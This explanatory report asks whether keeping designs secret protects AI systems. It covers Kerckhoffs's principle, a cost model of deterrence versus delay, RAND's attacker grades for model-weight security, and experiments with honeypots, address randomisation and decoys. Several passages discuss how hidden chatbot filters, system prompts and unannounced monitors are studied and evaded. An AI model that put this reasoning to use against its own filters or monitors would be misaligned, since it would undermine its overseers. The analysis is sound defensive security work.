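# Does security through obscurity protect AI systems? Deterrence, delay and security against a capable attacker

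## What counts as security through obscurity?

Security through obscurity means defending a system by keeping attackers ignorant of how it works. A company might refuse to say which encryption method its product uses, put its administration page at an unlisted address, or screen requests to its chatbot with a filter it never mentions. Computer security engineers mostly use the phrase as a criticism. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), which looks for lessons for AI in the history of computer security, describes a broad consensus against relying on the practice, which the field reached only after decades of argument with industry.

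The same paper grants that the intuition behind the practice is technically correct. If a system has good defences and its workings are also hidden, attackers have to figure out how it works before they can look for a weakness. The dispute is over how far defenders can rely on that extra work.

In this report, obscurity means keeping a system's construction, defences or location secret in order to protect it from attack. AI companies usually hide how they collect data, train their models and fine-tune them, but this doesn't count if a company does it only to stop rivals from copying it, because the company is then making no claim about security.

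### The enemy knows the system

The classic objection to obscurity comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, published by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs in January 1883. Kerckhoffs complained that French experts were recommending military ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve within an hour. He thought a few people exchanging letters for a short while could use almost any ingenious trick, but an army needs a system that all its commanders can share for years. He set six requirements for such a system. The second, and the famous one, is that it must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble.

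Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean keeping the physical apparatus secret (tables, code dictionaries, cipher machines), as distinct from the key, the small changeable secret that correspondents agree on. He argued that, even without treason, a code dictionary held by too many people could fall into enemy hands in any engagement one of them fought in. A system that had to be kept secret was also less useful, because the army could issue it to few people besides its commanders in chief.

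Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, gave the idea its modern form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which assumes that the enemy knows the system. Kerckhoffs had written a requirement for a product, whereas Shannon's assumption is for the person analysing it, who no longer has to guess how likely a leak is. ASECOLab's *Security by obscurity* points out that cryptographers have since gone further. They tacitly assume that if any feasible program could break a system, the attacker will find it, which makes the attacker an "omnipotent programmer". Real attackers are not omnipotent, and any protection obscurity gives comes from what they don't know or haven't worked out.

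Together, these ideas make up what engineers now call Kerckhoffs's principle: a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended it from ciphers to computer systems in 1975 under the name "open design". In the passage that the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) reproduces, they add that secrecy is unrealistic for any widely distributed system.

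### Why a key may be secret when a design should not be

A key is a secret too, so the principle can look like special pleading. The difference lies in what kind of secret it is.

Start with size. A key of *n* random bits has 2ⁿ possible values, all equally likely, and an attacker who can only guess will need about half that many tries on average. For a 128-bit key that is 2¹²⁷, or roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. At a trillion guesses a second the search would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years, some 400 million times the age of the universe. Each further bit doubles the attacker's work and costs the defender next to nothing. (All this supposes that the cipher has no flaw that makes guessing unnecessary, which is a question about the design.)

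Nobody can do this calculation for a secret design, because designers reuse familiar parts, which makes some guesses far better than others, and the attacker may not need to guess at all. According to the wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a serious enemy can buy the device and take it apart, watch the software as it runs, or bribe and threaten the people who know the design. The article also reproduces a 2009 post by the security researcher Steve Bellovin. A former official of the US National Security Agency's computer security centre had told him that the working assumption there was that serial number 1 of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

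A stolen key is also easier to replace than a stolen design. Correspondents can change a key in minutes, and the thief has to start again. A design is in every copy of the product and in the heads of everyone who worked on it, so changing it may take years. Kerckhoffs's third requirement asks for a key that people can remember without written notes and change whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint of the work, think that readers too often forget that the key must be easy to change. In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) concludes from the two requirements together that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

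A secret that is predictable or hard to replace can't do a key's job, even if it is called a key. MITRE, an American non-profit, gives examples of both in *CWE-656*, the entry for "Reliance on Security Through Obscurity" in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. One example is a program with a cryptographic key written into the code. Everybody who has the program has the key, and the maker can change it only by shipping a new version. Another example comes from TCP, the protocol that computers use to open connections over the internet. Its design relies on each connection starting from a number that outsiders don't know. Many implementations chose predictable numbers, and an attacker who guessed them could hijack or forge a connection.

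### Depending on a secret design, and merely having one

Kerckhoffs asked that a system stay secure even if the enemy has a copy. People often shorten the principle to "no security through obscurity" and wrongly take it to mean that a developer must publish everything. Bellovin wrote his post to correct this misreading. He argued that a designer who has met Kerckhoffs's standard does nothing wrong by keeping the copy out of the enemy's hands, since that adds one more hurdle. He recalled that British codebreakers working on the German Enigma machine ran into trouble because they didn't know how the keyboard connected to the rotors.

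Kerckhoffs is partly to blame for the confusion, because he urged the French army to replace its secret methods with a system that its military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. But he had a separate reason for this advice, which was that he expected officers who had studied codebreaking to stop making the mistakes that reveal the keys of good ciphers. One can accept his second requirement without agreeing that the army should make its methods public.

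*Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008), advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to federal agencies, states: "System security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components." This rules out depending on secrecy but still allows its use. The same list of principles also recommends defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system, and a hidden detail could be one of those layers.

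MITRE is more explicit, and says a product has this weakness when an attacker who learns a mechanism's algorithms or key data needs nothing more to defeat it. In its view, obscurity can be "one small part of defense in depth", because it makes more work for an attacker, but relying on it as the primary protection is a significant risk. MITRE advises designers always to ask whether knowing the code or design would be enough to break the mechanism. It also warns them not to count on an attacker lacking that knowledge, since a motivated adversary can reverse engineer the product (work out how it functions from the product itself).

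One test is therefore whether anything would still stop an attacker who had the plans. If not, the secrecy was the defence rather than an extra protection. Web developers used to fail this test with "hidden" form fields, which a page carries but does not display. They assumed that users would leave alone what they couldn't see, but anyone with a modified browser could change the values.

### What an AI system can hide

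A language model offered to the public is one part of a larger system. The model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training. It usually comes with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which users normally don't see. The system also has safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Ordinary software connects these parts. A company can hide any of them, but not always for the same purpose.

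If making one of these items public would itself be the harm, secrecy is the goal. If it would only make some other harm easier, secrecy is a means of defence, and Kerckhoffs's principle applies to it directly.

| What a developer can hide | What the secrecy is for |
|---|---|
| Weights | Mainly a goal: whoever has a copy can run the model |
| Training data | A goal where the data are private or commercially valuable; a means where knowing them would help someone attack the model |
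| System prompt | A goal where rivals would want the text; a means where it contains rules that users could get round after reading them |
| Safeguards | A means: what needs defending is the dangerous answer or action |
| Surrounding code | A goal as a trade secret; a means where the developer hopes that nobody will find its flaws |
| Existence of a defence | A means only |

Weights are the clearest case of secrecy as a goal, at least for developers who don't publish them (Meta, for one, has released models for anyone to download). But the principle still applies to the access controls and encryption that guard the weights, which should hold against a thief who knows exactly how the company has arranged its servers. Weights are also an awkward secret because they are enormous and because a stolen copy still works after the developer trains a new model. A thief can study that copy at leisure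 for ways past the safeguards trained into it, so keeping weights secret is also partly a means of protecting those safeguards.

Whether keeping a system prompt secret counts as security through obscurity depends on what the developer has put in it. Putting a password in a system prompt repeats the mistake of writing the key into the program. A list of forbidden subjects, with instructions for recognising them, is closer to a hidden form field if it works only because users haven't read it. Prompts, code and weights have all leaked from AI companies, so the thought experiment about publication is realistic.

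Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to apply to AI safeguards than to ciphers. A cipher's designer can publish everything except the key. A filter on a public chatbot has to serve millions of strangers while refusing some of their requests, and none of those strangers holds a secret that identifies them as legitimate. If the developer publishes how the filter works, there may be no secret left, and the filter then protects only if it correctly judges requests written by someone who has studied it. A developer can partly avoid this problem by reserving the riskier abilities for customers who prove who they are, which adds something like a key. For everyone else, the filter still has to work against people who know its design, so a developer who doubts the filter has a reason to hide it.

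The existence of a defence is the oddest item in the table. Someone who doesn't know about a monitor may not try to avoid it, and so be caught. But a monitor that nobody suspects can't deter anyone, so a developer who hides one loses the deterrent effect of announcing it.

### Two kinds of attacker, three results

Whether a hidden defence works depends on the attacker. An opportunistic attacker, such as a criminal who tries the same trick on ten thousand websites, wants any easy target and moves on when one takes more effort than the next. A capable attacker has the skill, money and motive to study a particular target until an attack succeeds. An example is an intelligence service that wants one company's model weights and can't substitute another company's data.

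Three different results can all pass for success:

- **Deterrence:** an attacker who could try decides not to, because the attempt looks too costly or too risky.
- **Delay:** the attack still succeeds, but later.
- **Protection:** the attack fails even when a capable attacker knows the design and keeps trying.

Kerckhoffs's principle is one standard for protection. The NIST guide sets a different standard alongside it, called "work factor": breaking a system should take more work than the result is worth to the attacker. A secret design can help meet this standard because attackers have to work to discover it, but how much it helps depends on how much work the attack takes and how much the target is worth to the attacker.

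In 1883, some authorities told Kerckhoffs that a cipher was good enough if it took the enemy three or four hours to break, because wartime orders matter for only that long. He admitted that this sounded reasonable but thought it was false. A message from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it stays sensitive for much longer. Once the enemy has worked out one message, they can also read every later message in the same key immediately. The authorities were defending weak ciphers, not secret designs, but Kerckhoffs's reply also applies to a hidden filter on an AI model. The first person to find a way past the filter may need weeks, but if that person shares the method, others can copy it until the filter changes.

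## How does deterring or delaying an attacker differ from stopping one?

Deterrence, delay and protection all look the same to a defender who hasn't lost anything yet. To tell them apart, it helps to look at the attacker's decision. Suppose he compares what he expects to gain with what he expects to lose. He will try an attack when

*pV* > *c* + *k* + *qF*

The letters stand for:

- *p*: the chance that the attack succeeds
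- *V*: what success is worth to the attacker
- *c*: the basic cost of the attack, which he would pay even with the plans in front of him
- *k*: the extra cost that obscurity adds, mainly the work of finding out how the system functions
- *q*: the chance that somebody catches him
- *F*: the penalty if somebody does

Obscurity raises *k*. It may also lower *p* on a first attempt, because an attacker who doesn't know the layout makes mistakes. Once he has learned the design, though, he has already paid *k*, and *p* goes back to almost what it would have been with no secrecy at all. (Almost, because the defender may have moved a few things in the meantime.)

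Good cryptography lowers *p* itself. An attacker who has read every plan still has practically no chance of guessing a random 128-bit key, so *pV* is close to zero however much he wants the prize. A system is protected if *p* stays near zero even after the attacker has spent *k*. Deterrence only requires that he expect to spend more on the attack than he would gain, so that he stays away from a system he might well have broken into. If the attack is still worth trying and still works after he has spent *k*, obscurity has only delayed him.

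### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented.

| Attacker | *pV* | *c* | *k* | *qF* | Expected profit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist, no obscurity | $250 | $50 | $0 | $100 | $100 | Tries |
| Opportunist, obscurity | $250 | $50 | $300 | $100 | −$200 | Leaves |
| Opportunist, ten identical targets | $250 | $50 | $30 | $100 | $70 | Returns |
| Capable attacker, no obscurity | $5 million | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $4.8 million | Tries |
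| Capable attacker, obscurity | $5 million | $200,000 | $1 million | $0 | $3.8 million | Tries |

The opportunist has a 50% chance of taking $500 from a small company's website and a 1% risk of a $10,000 penalty, an average cost of $100. If he already knows how the site works, he expects to gain $100. If he must first spend $300 finding out, he expects to lose $200, so he goes elsewhere. Keeping the design secret hasn't improved the site's other defences, and he would still get in half the time if somebody told him how it works.

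The capable attacker is a foreign intelligence service with a 50% chance of stealing something worth $10 million to it. It doesn't expect anyone to arrest its staff, so the penalty is zero. If secrecy forces it to spend $1 million on research, its expected profit falls by about a fifth and it still attacks. It would give up only if the secrecy cost it more than $4.8 million.

Suppose secrecy also halves the chance of success, from 50% to 25%. This alone would turn the opportunist away, because he would expect to gain $125 and pay $150. The intelligence service would still expect a profit of $1.3 million on its first attempt, and it can try again if it fails. Ten independent attempts at 25% each give it a 94% chance of at least one success, and in practice it would probably learn something from each failure.

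This simple model leaves out, among other things, the fact that attackers misjudge their chances and that some enjoy the work. NUPI, the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, also describes deterrence as changing an actor's assessment of drawbacks and benefits, but treats it as psychological because the result depends on which threats the adversary finds credible. This limits obscurity, which deters only attackers who have some idea beforehand of how much work it will make for them.

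Suppose the opportunist starts because he wrongly expects an easy job. By the time he discovers that the research will cost $300, he has already spent $220. He can't recover that money, so only the remaining $80 of the research cost matters to his decision. Finishing will cost him $230, including the risk of punishment, for an expected gain of $250. He carries on, although he would not have started if he had known the full cost.

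### Attackers pay for a discovery once

The opportunist's research costs him $300 whether he uses the result on one website or on ten. If ten sites run the same software with the same hidden details, the research costs him $30 a site, and he expects to make $70 from each. Four sites would be enough to make the attack worthwhile again, since he would spend $75 a site on research and expect to make $25. He could also sell the result or post it on a forum, and the next attacker would pay little or nothing for it.

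*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on how AI companies could protect their models from theft, describes the same economics. States and other large organisations invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software because they can use each flaw in many operations. Once they have found one, using it again may cost very little. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's safety by the price of a single attack. An analyst might estimate that a way into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that has already developed one pays far less than that for its next operation.

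The WannaCry ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for ransom, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Even if finding the flaw it exploited had cost $1 million, that would come to $5 per computer. Between 2015 and 2018, the makers of the SamSam ransomware attacked organisations that hadn't updated their software, using flaws that researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012. By 2018 they had reportedly made $5.9 million. RAND also points to toolkits such as Metasploit, which let people with very little expertise use skilled researchers' work to probe systems for a wide variety of known flaws.

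Attackers have one reason to use a flaw they have discovered sparingly: every use risks revealing it. A state that uses a rare flaw against a minor target may not be able to use it later against a major one. This helps minor targets, but only while the flaw stays rare.

A defender can also stop attackers from sharing the cost by making the targets differ. If each of the ten websites hid its administration page at its own random address, $300 of research would open only one site. But a hidden detail that is random, different for each system and easy to replace is more or less a key. AI companies, however, often put one filter in front of all their customers, so a method that somebody finds through one account should also work through the others.

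All this supposes that finding things out stays expensive, and AI tools may bring *k* down directly.

### Raising the cost or raising the penalty

Writers on international security distinguish deterrence by denial, where the defender makes an attack harder or less likely to work, from deterrence by punishment, where the defender threatens to make the attacker suffer afterwards. Obscurity is mostly a form of denial, which affects *p*, *c* and *k*, while punishment affects *q* and *F*.

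Either obscurity or a higher risk of arrest can deter the opportunist. Raising his risk of arrest from 1% to 4% increases the expected penalty from $100 to $400. He then expects to lose $200 even without obscurity, the same as when the research cost him $300. If he attacks more targets, his research cost per target falls, but he faces the 4% risk each time. Over ten targets, he has about a one-in-three chance of being arrested at least once.

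Deterrence by punishment requires somebody to identify the attacker and be able to reach him. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the American political scientist Joseph Nye argues that this matters less than people think, because the difficulty of tracing an attack does not hinder deterrence by denial, by entanglement (the attacker would damage his own interests) or by normative taboos. A hidden design is as hard for an anonymous attacker to uncover as for an identified one.

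Nye also thinks that comparisons with nuclear weapons have misled people about what deterrence can achieve online. Nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention, but *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* likens much of what happens on computer networks to crime, which the United States tries to deter with only partial success. By that standard, secrecy that turns away most opportunists is useful. The same standard would be a poor one for model weights, because a single theft may be enough to do the damage.

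Capable attackers can also be deterred. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, accepts that a major military or intelligence agency can probably get through most defences with time and effort, but argues that effective defence combined with a threat of punishment can still influence the agency's calculations. An extra $1 million of research didn't deter the invented intelligence service, but a 50% chance of sanctions costing $10 million would cancel its expected gain of $5 million, and it would stay away. However, a government might not impose such sanctions over a stolen AI model, and the developer can't make that decision.

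### When a delay is worth having

Making an attack slower is useful only if the defender does something with the time. Schwartau, an American security writer, turned this into a rule that he calls time-based security:

*P* > *D* + *R*

*P* is how long a barrier holds, *D* is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and *R* is how long the defender then takes to react. The defender can react only after detecting the attack, so the barrier must hold for longer than *D* + *R*. Schwartau calls *P* "protection", but it is delay in the sense used here, because he expects every barrier to fail eventually.

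The rule comes naturally to safe makers because they can test how long a metal wall lasts against a given cutting torch, and a bank can compare that with the time the police take to arrive. Schwartau's own example is a jewellery shop with an ordinary plate-glass window, which doesn't delay robbers at all. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers allow themselves two minutes before the police come, so the shop is exposed for 121 seconds. The owner cares about how much they can carry off in that time.

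Schwartau then calculates how long an intruder would have in a computer network whose alarm recognises an attack in 10 seconds. The alarm takes 2 minutes to notify someone, who needs 5 minutes to get to a screen (which he thinks generous) and another 2 to fix the problem. Even with such fast detection, the intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau sets the barrier's own time at zero because he doesn't believe anybody can measure it, and he advises defenders to shorten detection and reaction times, which they can measure. A developer who took this advice would not count the time an attacker might need to uncover a secret design.

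That seems too strict when a defender can watch the attacker learning. Suppose that getting past an AI company's hidden filter takes three weeks of trial requests. If the company notices the trials after one week and takes another week to change the filter, the attacker's work is wasted. If it takes four weeks to notice, the attacker has a working method for two weeks before the filter changes.

Slowing an attacker's research doesn't give the defender more time to detect him if he works on his own copy, which may be downloaded software, a purchased device or stolen weights. The defender can't observe that work, even if it takes a year, and detection can't start until the attacker brings a finished method to the real system.

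The response also has to be able to undo the harm. A company can change a filter, but it can't recall stolen weights, so for weights the response must come before the copy has left the building. RAND's recommendations include a limit, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the machines that store a model. A terabyte takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte a second, and more than 11 days at a megabyte a second. This sort of delay doesn't depend on obscurity, because a thief who knows all about the limit still has to wait. (The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed sharply about it. Some thought the measure incredibly useful, and others thought it ineffective and harmful to normal work.)

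Delay can help even if the defender never responds, as long as the secret loses its value over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, discusses the "shelf life" of such secrets. Some give a company an advantage for only weeks, because a rival soon finds the same thing or something better, while others could stay valuable for years. Three months of secrecy may be enough for a minor training trick, but it is little use for a technique that will still matter in five years. Kerckhoffs made the same point to the officials who were satisfied with a cipher that lasted a few hours.

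### Open design and work factor

A defender needs a value for *k* to use the cost model, but computer scientists have doubted for half a century that anyone can supply one.

The doubt goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They proposed the principle of open design because a widely distributed system is hard to keep secret, many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without the review endangering it, and a sceptical user can check that the system is good enough for his purposes. In the cost model, a designer who follows this principle sets *k* to zero from the start and has to get safety from something else.

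Saltzer and Schroeder were warier of "work factor", which in their version compares what it takes to get round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. They presented it separately from their main principles, as an idea from physical security that applied only imperfectly to computers.

Sometimes a designer can easily calculate how long an attack would take with given equipment. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. Someone who has to type each guess at a terminal may never get through them, so four letters might be enough. A large computer making a million guesses a second would try them all in under half a second, so against that attacker four letters would be far too few.

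Many mechanisms don't allow such a calculation. If a system correctly refuses every unauthorised request, trying requests one after another will never work. The attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail by accident or look for a mistake a programmer made when building the mechanism. Unlike the time it takes to cut through a safe door with a torch, the time it takes to find an unknown mistake can't be measured in advance. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long the wait or the search would take.

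The cost of uncovering a secret design is just as hard to estimate, and it varies between attackers. One group might spend $1 million taking a product apart, while another learns the design from a former employee for almost nothing. If the people who learn the secret pass it on, the relevant figure is the least that any of them spent, which the defender is unlikely to know.

Saltzer and Schroeder had similar doubts about another idea borrowed from physical security, recording break-ins reliably instead of preventing them. Such a record is useful because, for example, an army that knows the enemy has seen its plan can draw up a new one. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet provides this kind of record, since a thief must damage the cabinet to get at the papers. But breaking into a computer usually damages nothing physical, and a clever intruder can erase the record. Schwartau's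 rule has the same problem, because its formula needs a detection time and an alarm that an intruder can silence doesn't provide one.

### How RAND grades attackers and defences

In 2024, RAND classified attackers instead of pricing each attack. It described five kinds of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and asked what a company would need to stop each kind. It calls the attackers' grades operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and the matching defences security levels (SL1 to SL5).

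| Attacker | Roughly equivalent to | Budget, up to | What the matching level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, for several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stop them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stop most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with fewer resources but good access | $1 million | SL3: likely stop them |
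| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | $10 million | SL4: likely stop most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | SL5: plausibly stop most |

RAND based the levels on published evidence and interviews with about 30 experts in security and AI. It listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and the experts estimated how feasible each was for each kind of attacker. RAND then assigned each security measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters became feasible. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for state-level attackers. The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about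 the stronger ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to OC5.

The grades describe operations, so the same group can fall under different grades at different times. RAND puts a skilled hacking group in OC2 when it attacks at random or at low priority, and many well-known criminal groups in OC3 when they commit months and a large budget to one operation. A secret that deters a group while it is looking for any target may therefore have no effect once the same group has chosen one.

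In the invented example, having to uncover a hidden design for $1 million raises the cost of attacking the $10 million target to $1.2 million. The attack is still a good investment, but it costs more than the largest OC3 budget. So obscurity can shut out a criminal gang that wants to attack but can't afford to, at least until someone finds a cheaper way to learn the design. An OC4 operation can afford the attack, and the extra $1 million is only a thousandth of an OC5 budget.

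From SL3 upwards, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. Attackers may be insiders, know of unreported flaws, or have spent more time studying the system than its developers. This is close to Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system. RAND concludes that defences must overlap, and it asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It still recommends some secrecy. Designating details of the weights' security system as sensitive is one item in its long SL4 list, which also covers guards, isolated storage and specialised hardware.

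RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that it would probably take help from the national security community. Several later works build on its scheme:

- Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme in the United States to reach that level. Sella Nevo was the lead author of the 2024 report.
- *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts an existing NIST catalogue of security controls to AI data centres. Its first version lists 43 controls, concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff that take years to prepare, and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029.
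- Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scheme from weights to techniques and design know-how, with 44 ways of attack and a separate set of five levels.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the 2024 grades of attacker, including their budgets. This may make the defences look stronger than they are, because Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable, so that $10,000 would buy a better attack than it did in 2024. They also found that experts rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting wrongly configured systems and learning things from former employees. These methods work mainly because of the defender's lapses, so an amateur may be able to get the plans for a design that would be very expensive for an outsider to work out.

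### Why an absence of attacks proves little

If a company hides its design and detects no breaches for a year, that doesn't show that its security works, because the cost model allows for other explanations. Attackers may have decided that the target wasn't worth the effort, or they may still be studying it. It's also possible that nobody wanted what the company had, or that someone has already taken it without leaving a trace.

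RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay inside a system for years before being discovered. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate of the danger based only on detected attacks will therefore be too low.

Even a company with perfect records couldn't tell deterrence from protection by counting break-ins. When the invented opportunist sees that the research will cost $300 and leaves, the company records no break-in, just as it would if nobody could enter the system. The difference will matter once someone publishes the design, because the deterred attackers will come back and the system will let half of them in.

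Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a single successful attack shows a system to be insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. His main concern is how this affects security advice. Claims that a measure is sufficient eventually get corrected when somebody breaks in, but refuting a claim that a measure is necessary would require showing that a system is secure without it. "You must hide your design to be safe" is a claim about necessity, so by Herley's argument experience can never disprove it, and a company that believes it can go on believing it through any number of years without a break-in.

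Experiments can measure deterrence better than one company's records can, by exposing similar systems with and without obscurity and comparing how attackers treat them. To learn about protection, a company has to remove *k* from the sum by giving skilled testers the plans and paying them to break in. RAND's SL3 benchmark describes roughly this kind of test, with an elite outside team that has substantial funding and access to the design and code. If the team gets in easily, the years without recorded incidents were due to deterrence, luck or poor detection rather than protection. If it fails after a long and well-funded attempt, the company has some evidence of protection, though a better team might still succeed.

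## When has obscurity turned attackers away or slowed them?

Criminologists have run comparisons of this kind on honeypots, which are computers that researchers set up for intruders to break into. Their best-known trials tested a warning, which is nearly the opposite of a secret, but the results still matter here because obscurity can deter only attackers who will change their minds when an attack starts to look like a bad idea.

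### What a warning does to an intruder

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments, one with 86 honeypots and one with 502. Some of the honeypots, picked at random, showed a warning banner to anyone who broke in, and the others showed no banner. The researchers observed 1,058 break-ins in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second.

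The banner made visits significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of break-ins. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with a lot of bandwidth. The cost model would predict this if a fast connection makes a hijacked computer more valuable.

Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that the offender goes ahead but limits the offense in some way. Intruders who leave sooner may not do less damage, though, so Testa and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, looked at what intruders did once inside, with or without a banner and with or without administrator access. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *David Maimon*, the banner had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders looked around the computer or changed file permissions. There is therefore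 decent evidence that a threat shortens visits, but not that it prevents harm.

The banner also appeared only after the break-in, when the intruder had already done most of the work. A warning visible beforehand might have kept more people out. Nobody had targeted these honeypots for something valuable inside them, so the trials measured how opportunistic attackers behave and are a poor guide to what an intelligence service would do.

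### Hiding from attackers who try every door

Some simple forms of hiding work before a break-in. For example, a computer accepts connections on numbered ports, and each service has a customary number. SSH, which administrators use to log in remotely, normally uses port 22, but some administrators move it to an unusual port.

There are 65,535 ports to choose from. A program that checks only port 22 on a million computers makes a million attempts, but checking every port on all of them would take about 65.5 billion. An opportunist has little reason to do that while plenty of computers still use port 22. Someone targeting one particular computer needs at most 65,535 attempts to find the right port, which take just over a minute at a thousand a second.

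Honeypots can count how many strangers try each port, but many of these attempts are guesses at weak passwords, which would fail anyway on a computer with a strong one. Moving the service to another port may therefore greatly reduce the number of logged attempts without preventing any break-ins. A fair test would compare break-ins on computers that have the same weakness and differ only in the port.

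A better argument for moving the port is that attackers scan the usual port first. When somebody discovers a flaw in the service itself, an administrator who has already moved the service gets some extra time to install the update.

In 2015, a plugin for WordPress, a popular publishing program, was found to have a flaw that let outsiders copy a site's database, and bots were searching the web for sites that used it. One blog owner who used the plugin had already changed the standard prefix of his database tables, "wp_", to a random one, a step that security guides often recommend and critics often dismiss as worthless. Other sites were wrecked, but his was unharmed, and he installed the fix a few days later. Afterwards he found a published attack program for the flaw and tried it on his own site. It failed because it tried to read a table called "wp_users", which his site didn't have.

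This is an anecdote about one site, and people are more likely to tell such stories when they end well. It doesn't show that any bot tried to attack the site while the flaw was open, and the owner thought a different query would probably have worked. Still, the random prefix stopped the standard version of the attack, and an opportunist with many other sites to try has little reason to write another version.

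### A secret of 16 bits

It's hard to say how long a changed prefix will delay an attacker, but researchers have measured the delay from randomised memory addresses. Many attacks on software make a program jump to code already in the computer's memory, which requires the code's address. Operating systems therefore load parts of a program at random addresses. An attacker can have a copy of the program and a full description of the defence and still not know where the code is.

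Shacham and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked Apache, a widely used web server, on a 32-bit Linux system. They had to guess only 16 bits of the hidden address, which leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible positions. Trying them one by one takes about 32,768 guesses on average. The attack took 216 seconds on average, so the hidden address delayed them by less than four minutes. They concluded that an ordinary exploit (a working attack program) could be converted to beat the randomisation and would be just as effective, only a little slower.

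Picking a new address after every wrong guess only doubles the attacker's work, as one more secret bit would. The attacker can no longer rule out addresses already tried, so the average number of tries rises from about 32,768 to 65,536.

Adding many bits is far more effective. The table assumes that the attacker keeps up the same speed as in the experiment.

| Unknown bits | Possible positions | Average time to find the right one |
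|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 216 seconds |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 15 hours |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 164 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 billion years |

A random address is already much like a key, and the defender can replace it by restarting the program. At 16 bits it is just too small. With enough bits, guessing stops being a practical attack. (It can still leak, like any key. If another flaw in the program reveals the address, the attacker needs only one try, however many bits there are.)

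Critics complained that the experiment favored the attackers. The server accepted 150 connections at once, and the attack apparently ran over a local network, where connecting is perhaps a hundred times faster than over the internet. If every try took a hundred times as long, the average time would rise to six hours. That would be a big improvement for the defender, but an attacker can leave a program running overnight.

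Hiding the position helps more if somebody notices the failed guesses. A wrong guess usually crashes the process that receives it, and thousands of crashes in a few minutes are hard to miss. Supporters of a proposed watcher program, which would block the attacker after about half a second, calculated that he could make roughly 17 guesses before then. His chance of hitting the right position would be 17 in 65,536, or about 1 in 3,900. The 16 bits hold for under four minutes when nobody is watching, but with the watcher they are a fairly good defence, provided that the attacker can't come back from a new internet address.

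### Telling people that there are decoys

Defenders can also hide real machines among decoys that look like them, so an attacker who can see the whole network still doesn't know which parts matter. Security people often assume that decoys work only if attackers don't suspect they are there. The Tularosa study tested that assumption in an experiment with professional "red teamers" (people whom organisations pay to attack their systems).

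Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed results from 123 participants who each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network. The network had 50 real computers, plus 50 decoys for about half of the participants. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attempt to break into one failed. Some participants in each half read an extra sentence in their instructions: "There may be deception on the network."

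| Group | People | Successful exploits reported, average | Attacks detected on real machines through one well-known flaw, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

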